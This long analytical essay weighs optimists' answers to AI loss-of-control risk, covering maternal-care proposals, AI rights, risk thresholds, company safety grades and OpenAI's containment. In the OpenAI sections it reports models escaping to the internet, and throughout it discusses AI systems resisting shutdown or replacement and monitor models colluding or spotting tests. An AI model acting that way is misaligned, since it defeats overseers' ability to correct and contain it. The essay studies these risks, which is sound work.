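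Some results would strengthen the case for handing alignment research to AI agents. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one group of agents hide errors in alignment research while people, helped by other agents, try to find them. If reviewers found 95 of 100 planted errors, a developer would have a first estimate of how many errors reviewers miss, though it would probably be too low because the errors that survive training are the ones reviewers are bad at finding. They also suggest giving agents the notes from finished research projects that were not in their training data, to see whether the agents reach the conclusions that held up. Non-experts could also judge work in a field where experts know the right answer, which would show how well a review method works when reviewers lack expertise.

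A harder test would be to have the automated researchers predict, before developers train the next model, which kinds of misbehavior will appear in it and which fixes will still work. If their predictions were correct over several generations, and over gaps wider than the one between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, that would be evidence that they understand something about systems more capable than themselves. The predictions would have to include kinds of failure that people hadn't listed in advance.

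None of these results would help if the developer went ahead regardless. Pachocki writes that confidence in safety has to limit how far developers scale their systems, and wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce a common standard. He doesn't say in the essay how much confidence is enough, or which result would lead OpenAI to conclude that its automated researchers had failed.

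## Answers in which people are safe without being in control

Some optimists expect people to be safe even if they lose control. Either safety or control can exist without the other. A patient under anesthetic has no control over the operation but is safe with a skilled surgeon who means well. People in full command of their AI systems could still use them to fight a war that killed everyone.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do not count a mere loss of political control as destruction, so their P(doom) figures exclude it. Their "alignment fan" has a P(doom) of 21.6 percent. If AI systems ended up in political control in a quarter of the futures in which people survive, the chance of losing either survival or control would be about 41 percent.

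People who survived without control might still live badly. In their reply to Vredenburgh, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would stay in that state, because competition for resources strong enough to push them down to subsistence would probably push them below it. But humans have driven many wild animals onto poor land without meaning them harm, and left them that land only because it wasn't worth taking. Optimists who promise safety should therefore say what kind of life people would have.

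"We won't need control" is a legitimate answer for someone worried about extinction, but it doesn't address the concern of someone who wants people to go on governing themselves. In either case, the optimist still has to explain what would give powerful systems a reason to keep people safe, how people could check for that reason before giving up control, and what would make it last. A patient can look up a surgeon's record before an operation and complain afterward, but people who had permanently handed over control might have no way to correct a mistake.

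### A mother's care

Geoffrey Hinton thinks that keeping people dominant and AI submissive won't work. He expects any smart agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, and to manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts." When he proposed this in August 2025, he said it wasn't clear to him how to do it technically (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*).

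He has since developed the idea but has not filled that gap. TechCentral.ie quotes him as wanting AI mothers instead of AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reported that in spring 2026 he told a Toronto conference that AI should care more about us than about itself, and that only such systems would protect us from rogue ones. This requires more than minimal alignment, since a system with no aims against people might still stand by while another system killed them. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far."

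Hinton said in September that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from us to get things done, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He hasn't given up on control altogether, though. In October, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026).

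Hinton thinks the care would last because most AI mothers wouldn't want us to die, and so wouldn't want to lose the instinct. This is a good but limited argument. A system that wants people to live has a reason to refuse any change that would stop it wanting that. But a system with a slightly wrong motive, such as wanting people to be safe but caring nothing for their freedom, would resist correction for the same reason. The argument also doesn't cover changes that the system doesn't choose or foresee, such as a side effect of further learning. Hinton himself has questioned whether a protective drive could endure in systems able to change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

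A common objection is that computers lack the biology of care. An opinion piece on illuminem describes how hormones such as prolactin and oxytocin act on the brain's reward pathways, making adults who used to avoid infants eager to look after them. It concludes that developers can't simply code compassion and would need mechanisms with similar results. Lacking hormones doesn't by itself rule out care. A pump can do the work of a heart without being made of muscle, but engineers can build one because they know what a heart does. Nobody has a comparable description of care. Steven Byrnes said something close to this about the drives that make children kind.

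Instincts also respond to cues, which others can exploit. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks that have pushed the warblers' own eggs out of the nest. A caring AI might respond to a swindler who pretends to be helpless, or it might come to prefer simulated people who are easier to keep happy. Developers would have to make it care about actual people and what happens to them, and then find out whether they had succeeded. Good behavior wouldn't prove that they had, for the same reasons that any hidden aim is hard to detect. And if a caring superintelligence would often take control from people for their own good, as in Hinton's picture, a system taking control would no longer be a clear sign that something had gone wrong.

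The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objects to the goal itself. She told the conference where Hinton spoke that no one should have to give up their dignity, and that AI should preserve human agency. Unlike children, who grow up and stop depending on their mothers, people in Hinton's future would always depend on AI. According to one of his slides, the AI should want people to realize "their full but rather limited potential." Hinton can reply that the alternative is replacement ("If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me"), but that is a good reply only if there are no other options.

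Yann LeCun called Hinton's idea "a simplified version" of his own design, in a post quoted by TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn*. His guardrails would include empathy and subservience to humans, along with many simple rules such as not running people over, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He compares these guardrails to the parental drives that animals evolved.

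LeCun and Hinton agree less than this suggests. If a drunk man asks his household robot for the car keys, a subservient robot hands them over, while an empathetic one refuses, as a mother would. If the robot puts subservience first, people stay in control, and LeCun is proposing the arrangement that Hinton thinks a smarter machine will get around. If it puts empathy first, the robot decides when to obey.

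### An attempt to build it

When somebody asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, he answered, "Not really." Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, quotes that exchange and tries to build a very small version of the proposal. Balogh argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so in this version a "mother" network teaches a "child" network to care about third parties and is then removed.

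The child lives in a simulated world where people sometimes get thirsty and ask for water. It must bring the water within two steps, although it earns a reward for doing its own task instead. Sometimes the water is poisoned. The child learns to score each action from 0 to 1, with lower scores for actions that do more harm or make more harm unavoidable later. A veto then blocks every action that scores below 0.5, as long as at least one action scores higher. If the water is poisoned and two steps are left, doing its own task harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to help safely. That action therefore scores 0.2, and the veto allows the child only to replace the water.

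Balogh uses a veto because a reward can grow to outweigh a penalty. A child that loses 50 points for harming someone will avoid doing so when its own task earns 10 points, but not if the task later earns 100. With the veto, the size of the reward makes no difference. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, even after the mother had left.

The experiment gives a specific mechanism for creating and preserving a concern for others, which is more than Hinton had offered. But its guarantees cover only a world that Balogh described completely in advance, with 27 kinds of situation and a fixed list of harms. Balogh didn't test a child more capable than its mother, and didn't show in general whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism. The veto also works only while something protects it from the child. That makes it more like LeCun's guardrails than a mother's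 love, and if people have to protect it, they still need control over that part of the system.

### Many systems that restrain one another

Hinton expects most AI mothers to keep their maternal instinct, but some might not, and the rest would have to hold those back. Leonard Dung pointed out that such a world was missing from the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, who use a simple model of it in their reply to him.

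Suppose, for example, that each superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have a 60 percent chance of survival. If there are many, about 60 percent of them will be aligned. If they all bargain instead of fighting, the aligned systems should end up with roughly 60 percent of the resources, and people survive on that share. Anyone who dislikes risk would much prefer a guaranteed 60 percent of the resources to a 60 percent chance of getting all of them.

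Cappelen and colleagues then give three ways the model could fail, and invented numbers can illustrate how much each would matter.

The systems might fight. If each side's chance of winning matched its share of resources, people would again have a 60 percent chance of survival. If the fighting itself killed everyone a quarter of the time, that chance would fall to 45 percent.

Destroying humanity might also be easier than defending it. Suppose 40 of 100 systems are misaligned, and each of them makes one attempt, with a 1 percent chance of getting past the defenders. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 33 percent, however many resources the aligned systems hold.

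Or aligned systems might be weaker, because making a system safe reduces its ability somewhat. If each has half the bargaining power of a misaligned one, their share falls from 60 to about 43 percent. If the misaligned systems' resources then grew by 10 percent a year and the aligned systems' by 8 percent, the aligned share would fall to about 23 percent after fifty years, and the misaligned systems would have less and less reason to honor the original bargain.

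The model also assumes that some systems turn out aligned when others don't. But if developers all use the same training method, it may work for every system or for none, and people would again have only a 60 percent chance. Many copies of one AI system wouldn't help much either, since copies that share a goal and can coordinate may act as a single party.

Dung's original example was harsher because it had many systems, all with bad aims. They might well restrain one another without protecting us, just as Russia, Prussia and Austria were wary of each other in the eighteenth century but still divided Poland among themselves. A balance of power gives people no say unless some powerful system wants them to survive.

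Mutual restraint therefore lowers the standard for alignment but doesn't remove the need for it. Developers would need to align enough systems, though not all of them, and those systems would need to stay strong enough to defend people. Optimists still have to explain how developers would achieve that and how anyone would know which systems were aligned.

### Rights and trade

People might also bargain with AI systems directly. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, said at the same conference as Hinton that building collaborative relationships with AI would be smarter than trying to instill human values in it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, and the law professor Peter Salib have worked out what might sustain such a relationship. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to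 make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can.

They start from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals would replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist. Since governments would side with the company, the system has a reason to disable them too. People can foresee the resistance and have a reason to strike early. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

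The table uses invented payoffs to show how trade could change the choice. Each number is what one side gets, and both sides face the same choice.

| Choice | Other side keeps the peace, no trade | Other side keeps the peace, with trade | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Attack | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whether the other side keeps the peace (8 rather than 5) or attacks (2 rather than 0). Trade adds 10 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, because each gives up things it values less than what it gets. People might supply computing power, for example, and receive a cancer treatment. Keeping the peace is now the best reply to a peaceful partner, but attacking is still the best reply to an attacker. With these payoffs, a side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than about 22 percent likely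 to do so. Rights would make peace possible but would not guarantee it. Britain and Germany, for example, traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war.

Salib and Goldstein explain why simpler measures would do less. Threatening to punish AI systems wouldn't deter them if they already expected to be shut down, because they would have nothing to lose. A promise never to shut them down would be hard to believe, since people could break it later and any gain to one side would be a loss to the other. A grand treaty in which both sides swore off violence would fail because, after a breach, there might be nobody left to sue. Small contracts would work better because a court can enforce each one and both sides lose future business if they cheat. Once AI systems own property, fines can also deter them.

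This answers part of the original question, because courts that can fine an AI system have some control over it. But companies would have to give up some of their own power to switch systems off or retrain them, because a contract would be worth little to a system whose owner could delete it when payment was due.

The main difficulty comes when AI systems no longer need people. Salib and Goldstein designed the proposal for moderately powerful systems, within a wide margin of human level, for which war with humanity would be risky. They accept that a much stronger system might need nothing from us and face no risk in destroying us. But they think comparative advantage may put that point a long way off, even for systems that outdo people at everything.

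Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could clean its laboratory in one hour, while a person would take five. The AI is better at both jobs, but it still gains by paying the person anything under $1,000 to clean. The argument is sound as long as the AI's time stays scarce. If it could run a cleaning robot for $20 a day, it wouldn't pay a person more than that, and $20 might not cover food and rent. Farm horses could still pull a plow after tractors arrived, but on most farms their work no longer paid for their feed.

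Comparative advantage also shows only that trading beats not trading, so an AI might still gain more by taking people's property. Suppose the AI in the table grew strong enough to seize everything people own at almost no risk, and that this was worth 20 to it. Peace with trade would still bring it only 15. An AI that cared about people might choose not to do this, but then people would be safe because it cared, and someone would have to explain how it came to care.

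The rights could even bring that day closer. Salib and Goldstein argue that gaining power through contracts is less likely to make AI systems dangerous than it seems, because the same rights give them more to lose from a conflict. That holds while a conflict would do them serious harm. A system that invested its earnings in data centers and robots could reduce that harm year by year without breaking any contracts.

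## How good an answer would have to be, and how company plans compare

The optimists' answers all leave something unexplained. Whether that matters depends on how much an answer has to show, and people who ask for a mechanism seldom say what would satisfy them.

### Four standards

Suppose a company claims that its most capable system will never copy itself out of the data center. The least anyone could ask for is a plausible story of how that could be true, for example that barriers keep the system off the internet and monitors catch any attempt to get through.

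A testable plan also needs to specify what result would count as failure and what the company would do in response. For example, the company might stage 1,000 escape attempts and promise to stop training if its monitors miss more than ten.

In a safety case, the company has to show that its test results support its safety claim. Monitors that catch 995 staged escape attempts could still miss a real one if the system is better at escaping than whoever staged them. So the company would need evidence that the staged attempts were as good as any the system could make. Google DeepMind's researchers have proposed two kinds of safety case, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In an inability case, the developer argues that a model couldn't do the harm if it tried, and in a control case, that safeguards would catch the attempt.

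A numerical bound is an upper limit on the chance of failure, such as one in a million per year, supported by a calculation that others can check.

A plausible story with some evidence behind it may be enough for a columnist who thinks people will probably be fine, but a company about to train a system smarter than humans needs more. The main dispute is whether the company needs a numerical estimate of the risk.

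### One in 100 million

Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Stuart Russell wants developers to show, before they release a product, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. In a December 2025 interview summarized by Shortform (2025), Russell put the threshold at less than one in 100 million a year.

Russell supports this figure by comparison with nuclear power, but not always with the same numbers. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year and concludes that the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In Koch's account, the meltdown risk is one in a million, and one in 100 million is roughly the risk from an asteroid. Because the starting points differ by a factor of ten, the reactor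 comparison is more an illustration of the limit than a derivation.

Both starting points are also stricter than the figures regulators have worked with. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year as a benchmark for serious core damage. The actual record is worse, at about one in 4,000. At least five power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation.

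A yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million may still be a reasonable limit. With about 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, fewer than airline crashes cause in most years. A yearly risk of 1 percent would amount to 80 million expected deaths a year.

An optimist can object that the limit ignores the lives AI might save. Suppose war and disease together have a one in 10,000 chance of ending civilization each year, and AI could halve that chance. A system that added a risk of one in a million would exceed Russell's limit a hundredfold and still leave people much safer. This is a good objection to a fixed limit, but a company relying on it would need evidence for the benefit as strong as its evidence about the harm.

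Russell says that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. He is comparing his limit of one in 100 million a year with company leaders' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, such as 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google and 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Spread over thirty years, a 10 percent chance is about 0.35 percent a year, or 350,000 times the limit, which is within Russell's range. Dividing 10 percent directly by the limit gives ten million, but that compares a total risk with a yearly one.

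Neither ratio deserves much weight, because the leaders' figures are guesses. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI lab a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and that almost nobody would fly on a plane that carried such a risk. Both points are fair. A guess of 10 percent shows that the person guessing can't rule out the danger, even though it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

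A yearly limit may also be the wrong kind of limit. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, distinguishes yearly risks, such as an asteroid strike, from risks that come with a single event, such as an invention. Suppose the first superintelligence carried a 10 percent risk on the day it started running and none afterward. Averaged over a century, that would be about 0.1 percent a year, but people would face all of it on the first day. Developers would need a limit for each new system as well as for each year.

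### Small numbers without failure data

Reactor designers can calculate very small risks because they can estimate from experience how often each part fails. Engineers have started many thousands of pumps, for example. Suppose a pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, its backup also fails once in 1,000, and an emergency water supply fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in 100 million attempts.

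Nobody has rates like these for the ways an AI system might turn against people, and a clean record is a poor substitute. After n years without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a limit of one in 100 million a year this way would require running a superintelligence for about 300 million years without a failure.

Theory can sometimes take the place of a track record. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They had no past failures to study and couldn't risk one, so they calculated, correctly, that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. But American weapon designers overlooked a reaction in one ingredient of Castle Bravo, a bomb tested in 1954, and the explosion was two and a half times as large as they had predicted.

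The possibility of such mistakes limits how low a believable risk estimate can be. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an argument for safety contains a serious error, and that the yearly risk would be one in 1,000 if it did. The total yearly risk is then at least one in 100,000, even if the argument's own estimate is one in a trillion. To get below Russell's limit, developers would need a theory of AI that they trusted about as much as physicists trusted theirs in 1945. Pachocki has conceded that developers have no satisfactory theory of generalization.

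The reactor comparison is therefore a better argument for having a limit than for expecting anyone to show soon that they have met it. Russell could accept this and say developers should wait until they can show that they have.

### Trial, repair and trust

Hardly any technology would have passed Russell's test when it was new. Nobody ever proved that a steam boiler couldn't explode. Engineers made boilers and aircraft safe by learning from accidents.

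We do without proof in other matters too. A woman who eats dinner at her sister's house can't prove that the food isn't poisoned, but nobody thinks she is reckless. Proof is most valuable against an adversary who is looking for a case nobody has covered. An optimist could say that ordinary confidence would be enough if developers had good evidence that a system wasn't looking for such a case.

But the woman has known her sister for decades, and she knows a good deal about people in general. Nobody has that kind of experience with a superintelligence. And as Roman Yampolskiy points out, an existential risk allows no second chance. A forum post about one of Amodei's essays, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, makes fun of relying on humanity's history of pulling through at the last minute, and compares it to Inspector Clouseau, the Flash and Buffy the Vampire Slayer, fictional characters who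 survive because somebody wants to make another episode.

Most failures of AI won't be final, so developers can still learn from them through trial and repair, as engineers did with boilers. For example, OpenAI changed how it contains its models after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A very strict limit makes sense for failures that people couldn't recover from, but it would be unreasonable to demand a limit of one in 100 million for every kind of misbehavior. To rely on trial and repair for a given system, someone has to show in a safety case that it can cause only recoverable failures.

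### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies, and one of its six subjects is existential safety. The reviewers consider four indicators:

- whether the company has published a credible, detailed strategy for preventing catastrophe
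- whether it monitors and controls its own models during internal use
- whether it publishes relevant safety research
- whether it supports safety research by outsiders

The first indicator is close to the question risk proponents ask optimists. Companies should have plans that are "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems", be able to show they would detect a misaligned system, and specify when they would halt.

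The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded nine AI companies on existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three, which scored higher because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The institute also found no public plan at any of the nine companies that gave a numerical estimate of the chance of control or alignment failing.

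The index also records how companies have weakened their promises to stop development. Google DeepMind first wrote that it "would" put development on hold, then that its response "may" involve doing so, and then dropped the commitment. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its most dangerous level. Anthropic gave up its 2023 commitment to pause on its own and made the new one depend partly on what competitors do. These promises were the part of each plan that covered what would happen after a failed test. Without them, a company can run every planned test and continue development whatever the results.

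There are good reasons to treat the grades as informed opinion. The evidence is mostly public, ends on June 3, and includes company statements that the institute couldn't verify. A company with a good but unpublished plan would get a low grade. Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and not all of them graded every subject.

The seven reviewers also included prominent people who warn about AI risk, among them Russell and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Others, such as Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, work on AI governance. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the choice of reviewers mattered. A more optimistic panel might well have given Anthropic a C,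 but the number of numerical plans available to review would have been the same.

### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI has published a good deal since the index's evidence cutoff. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for research, use by employees and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

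During research, models train without live internet access, behind network barriers that teams of OpenAI's models try to break through. Monitors track everything the most capable research models do. If one of them reaches the internet, an automated system alerts security staff and pauses the work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if that central system goes down.

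This is a testable plan for containing models during research. Outsiders could check whether the halt takes 35 seconds and how often the barriers hold, and OpenAI doesn't claim they always will. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to act, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. The switch also wouldn't stop a copy running on someone else's computers.

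OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases go further, covering technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI says safety cases are hard to make rigorous because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. For the same reason, a good test result for one generation of models may be weak evidence about the next.

OpenAI would also have to decide how much evidence is enough. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires it to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of its most dangerous models. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Words like "sufficiently" leave room for judgment, which may be unavoidable, but the people judging work for the company that wants to release the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in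 AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, many of which dated from a time when the dangers were theoretical.

### Layers that fail together

OpenAI calls its approach defense in depth. Like the Swiss cheese model, it relies on layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. This happened in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and monitors caught it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

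Enough independent safeguards could meet Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai's ten safeguards, each failing one time in ten, would all fail together only once in ten billion if their failures were independent. But if there is also a 1 percent chance of something that defeats every safeguard at once, such as a system that can fool any monitor people know how to build, the total risk is about 1 percent, and an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would make no difference. To meet Russell's limit, developers would also have to get the chance of a shared failure below one in 100 million.

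Dung and Mai argue that research should often favor a less reliable method if it fails for different reasons than other methods do. Suppose a developer's first safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second that also fails 10 percent of the time, always on the same occasions, leaves the chance of both failing at 10 percent. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the first, cuts that chance to 3 percent.

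Dung and Mai's list of shared weaknesses includes a nontechnical one, the "safety tax", which is the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. A company that can't accept that loss may drop several safeguards at once. The list also includes a sudden jump in capability, after which the safeguards that worked on earlier systems could all fail. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping other training methods in reserve, in case systems trained by the usual methods resist being shut down.

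OpenAI's layers of protection are more varied than a set of training methods would be, because a network barrier works the same way whatever goals a model has learned. But OpenAI also uses AI models to monitor its agents and look for holes in the barriers. If those models had the same harmful goal as the system they were guarding against, they might ignore its behavior and fail to report the holes. OpenAI could test for this by planting examples of bad behavior and holes in the barriers, then counting how many its models reported, though a model that recognized the test might report them all.

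### Asking for more time

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that it is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

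Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully people build it, and that the right choices can make it "very small". His estimate of 25 percent can be consistent with this if it allows for people choosing badly. But "very small" could mean one in a hundred or one in 100 million, and Russell would accept only the second.

The request for time is a partial concession, because a company that could already give assurance at its present speed would have much less reason to slow down. A risk proponent may take it as an admission that nobody has an answer, but it doesn't concede that none can be found, just as a surgeon who orders another scan isn't admitting that the operation is impossible. Amodei says he believes safe AI is possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

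A three-month waiting period for each model that ends whatever the tests find gives people time to discover problems, but no assurance that anyone will act on them. Its value therefore depends on the rest of the law, especially on whether a failed test would block the next model. Three months is also a short time to make progress on this problem, since OpenAI allowed its superalignment project four years to work on it.

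Paul Christiano made a more direct concession in September, when he joined the board and safety committee of OpenAI, one of the companies looking for a way to align superintelligence. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, as Axios reported.

Companies that call for a slower race also have mixed motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first made that call, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Russell is more sympathetic, and says in Fortune (2026) that he believes each of the leading chief executives wants to disarm but that investors would remove any who did so alone. Karpf and Russell can both be right, and either view supports rules that bind every company more than it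 supports trusting one.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal of that kind, in which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI accepts that companies owe an answer but has not settled how good it must be, because it has left open where the threshold lies and how a developer would pass.

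### A condition for building

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute organized, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Russell was among the first 800 or so people to sign. Altman and Amodei did not, although both had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

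Under this rule, an optimist would have to persuade most of the relevant scientists before building could be justified, however likely the optimist's forecast was to be right. That may be more practical than Russell's number, because scientists can take account of theory, experiments and small failures without turning them into one probability. But governments would have to decide whose opinion counts, and a consensus can be wrong or might never form. If scientists can learn how superintelligence behaves only by building it, the rule would amount to a permanent ban.

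Some supporters would accept that outcome because they think nobody should build something that can't be shown to be safe. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He worries that a ban wouldn't hold everywhere, and a ban that only careful developers obeyed could indeed make things worse. But that worry doesn't count against the condition itself. OpenAI came close to accepting the condition in 2023, when it made convincing other researchers part of its superalignment goal, though the statement's signatories want researchers to be convinced before anyone builds the system.
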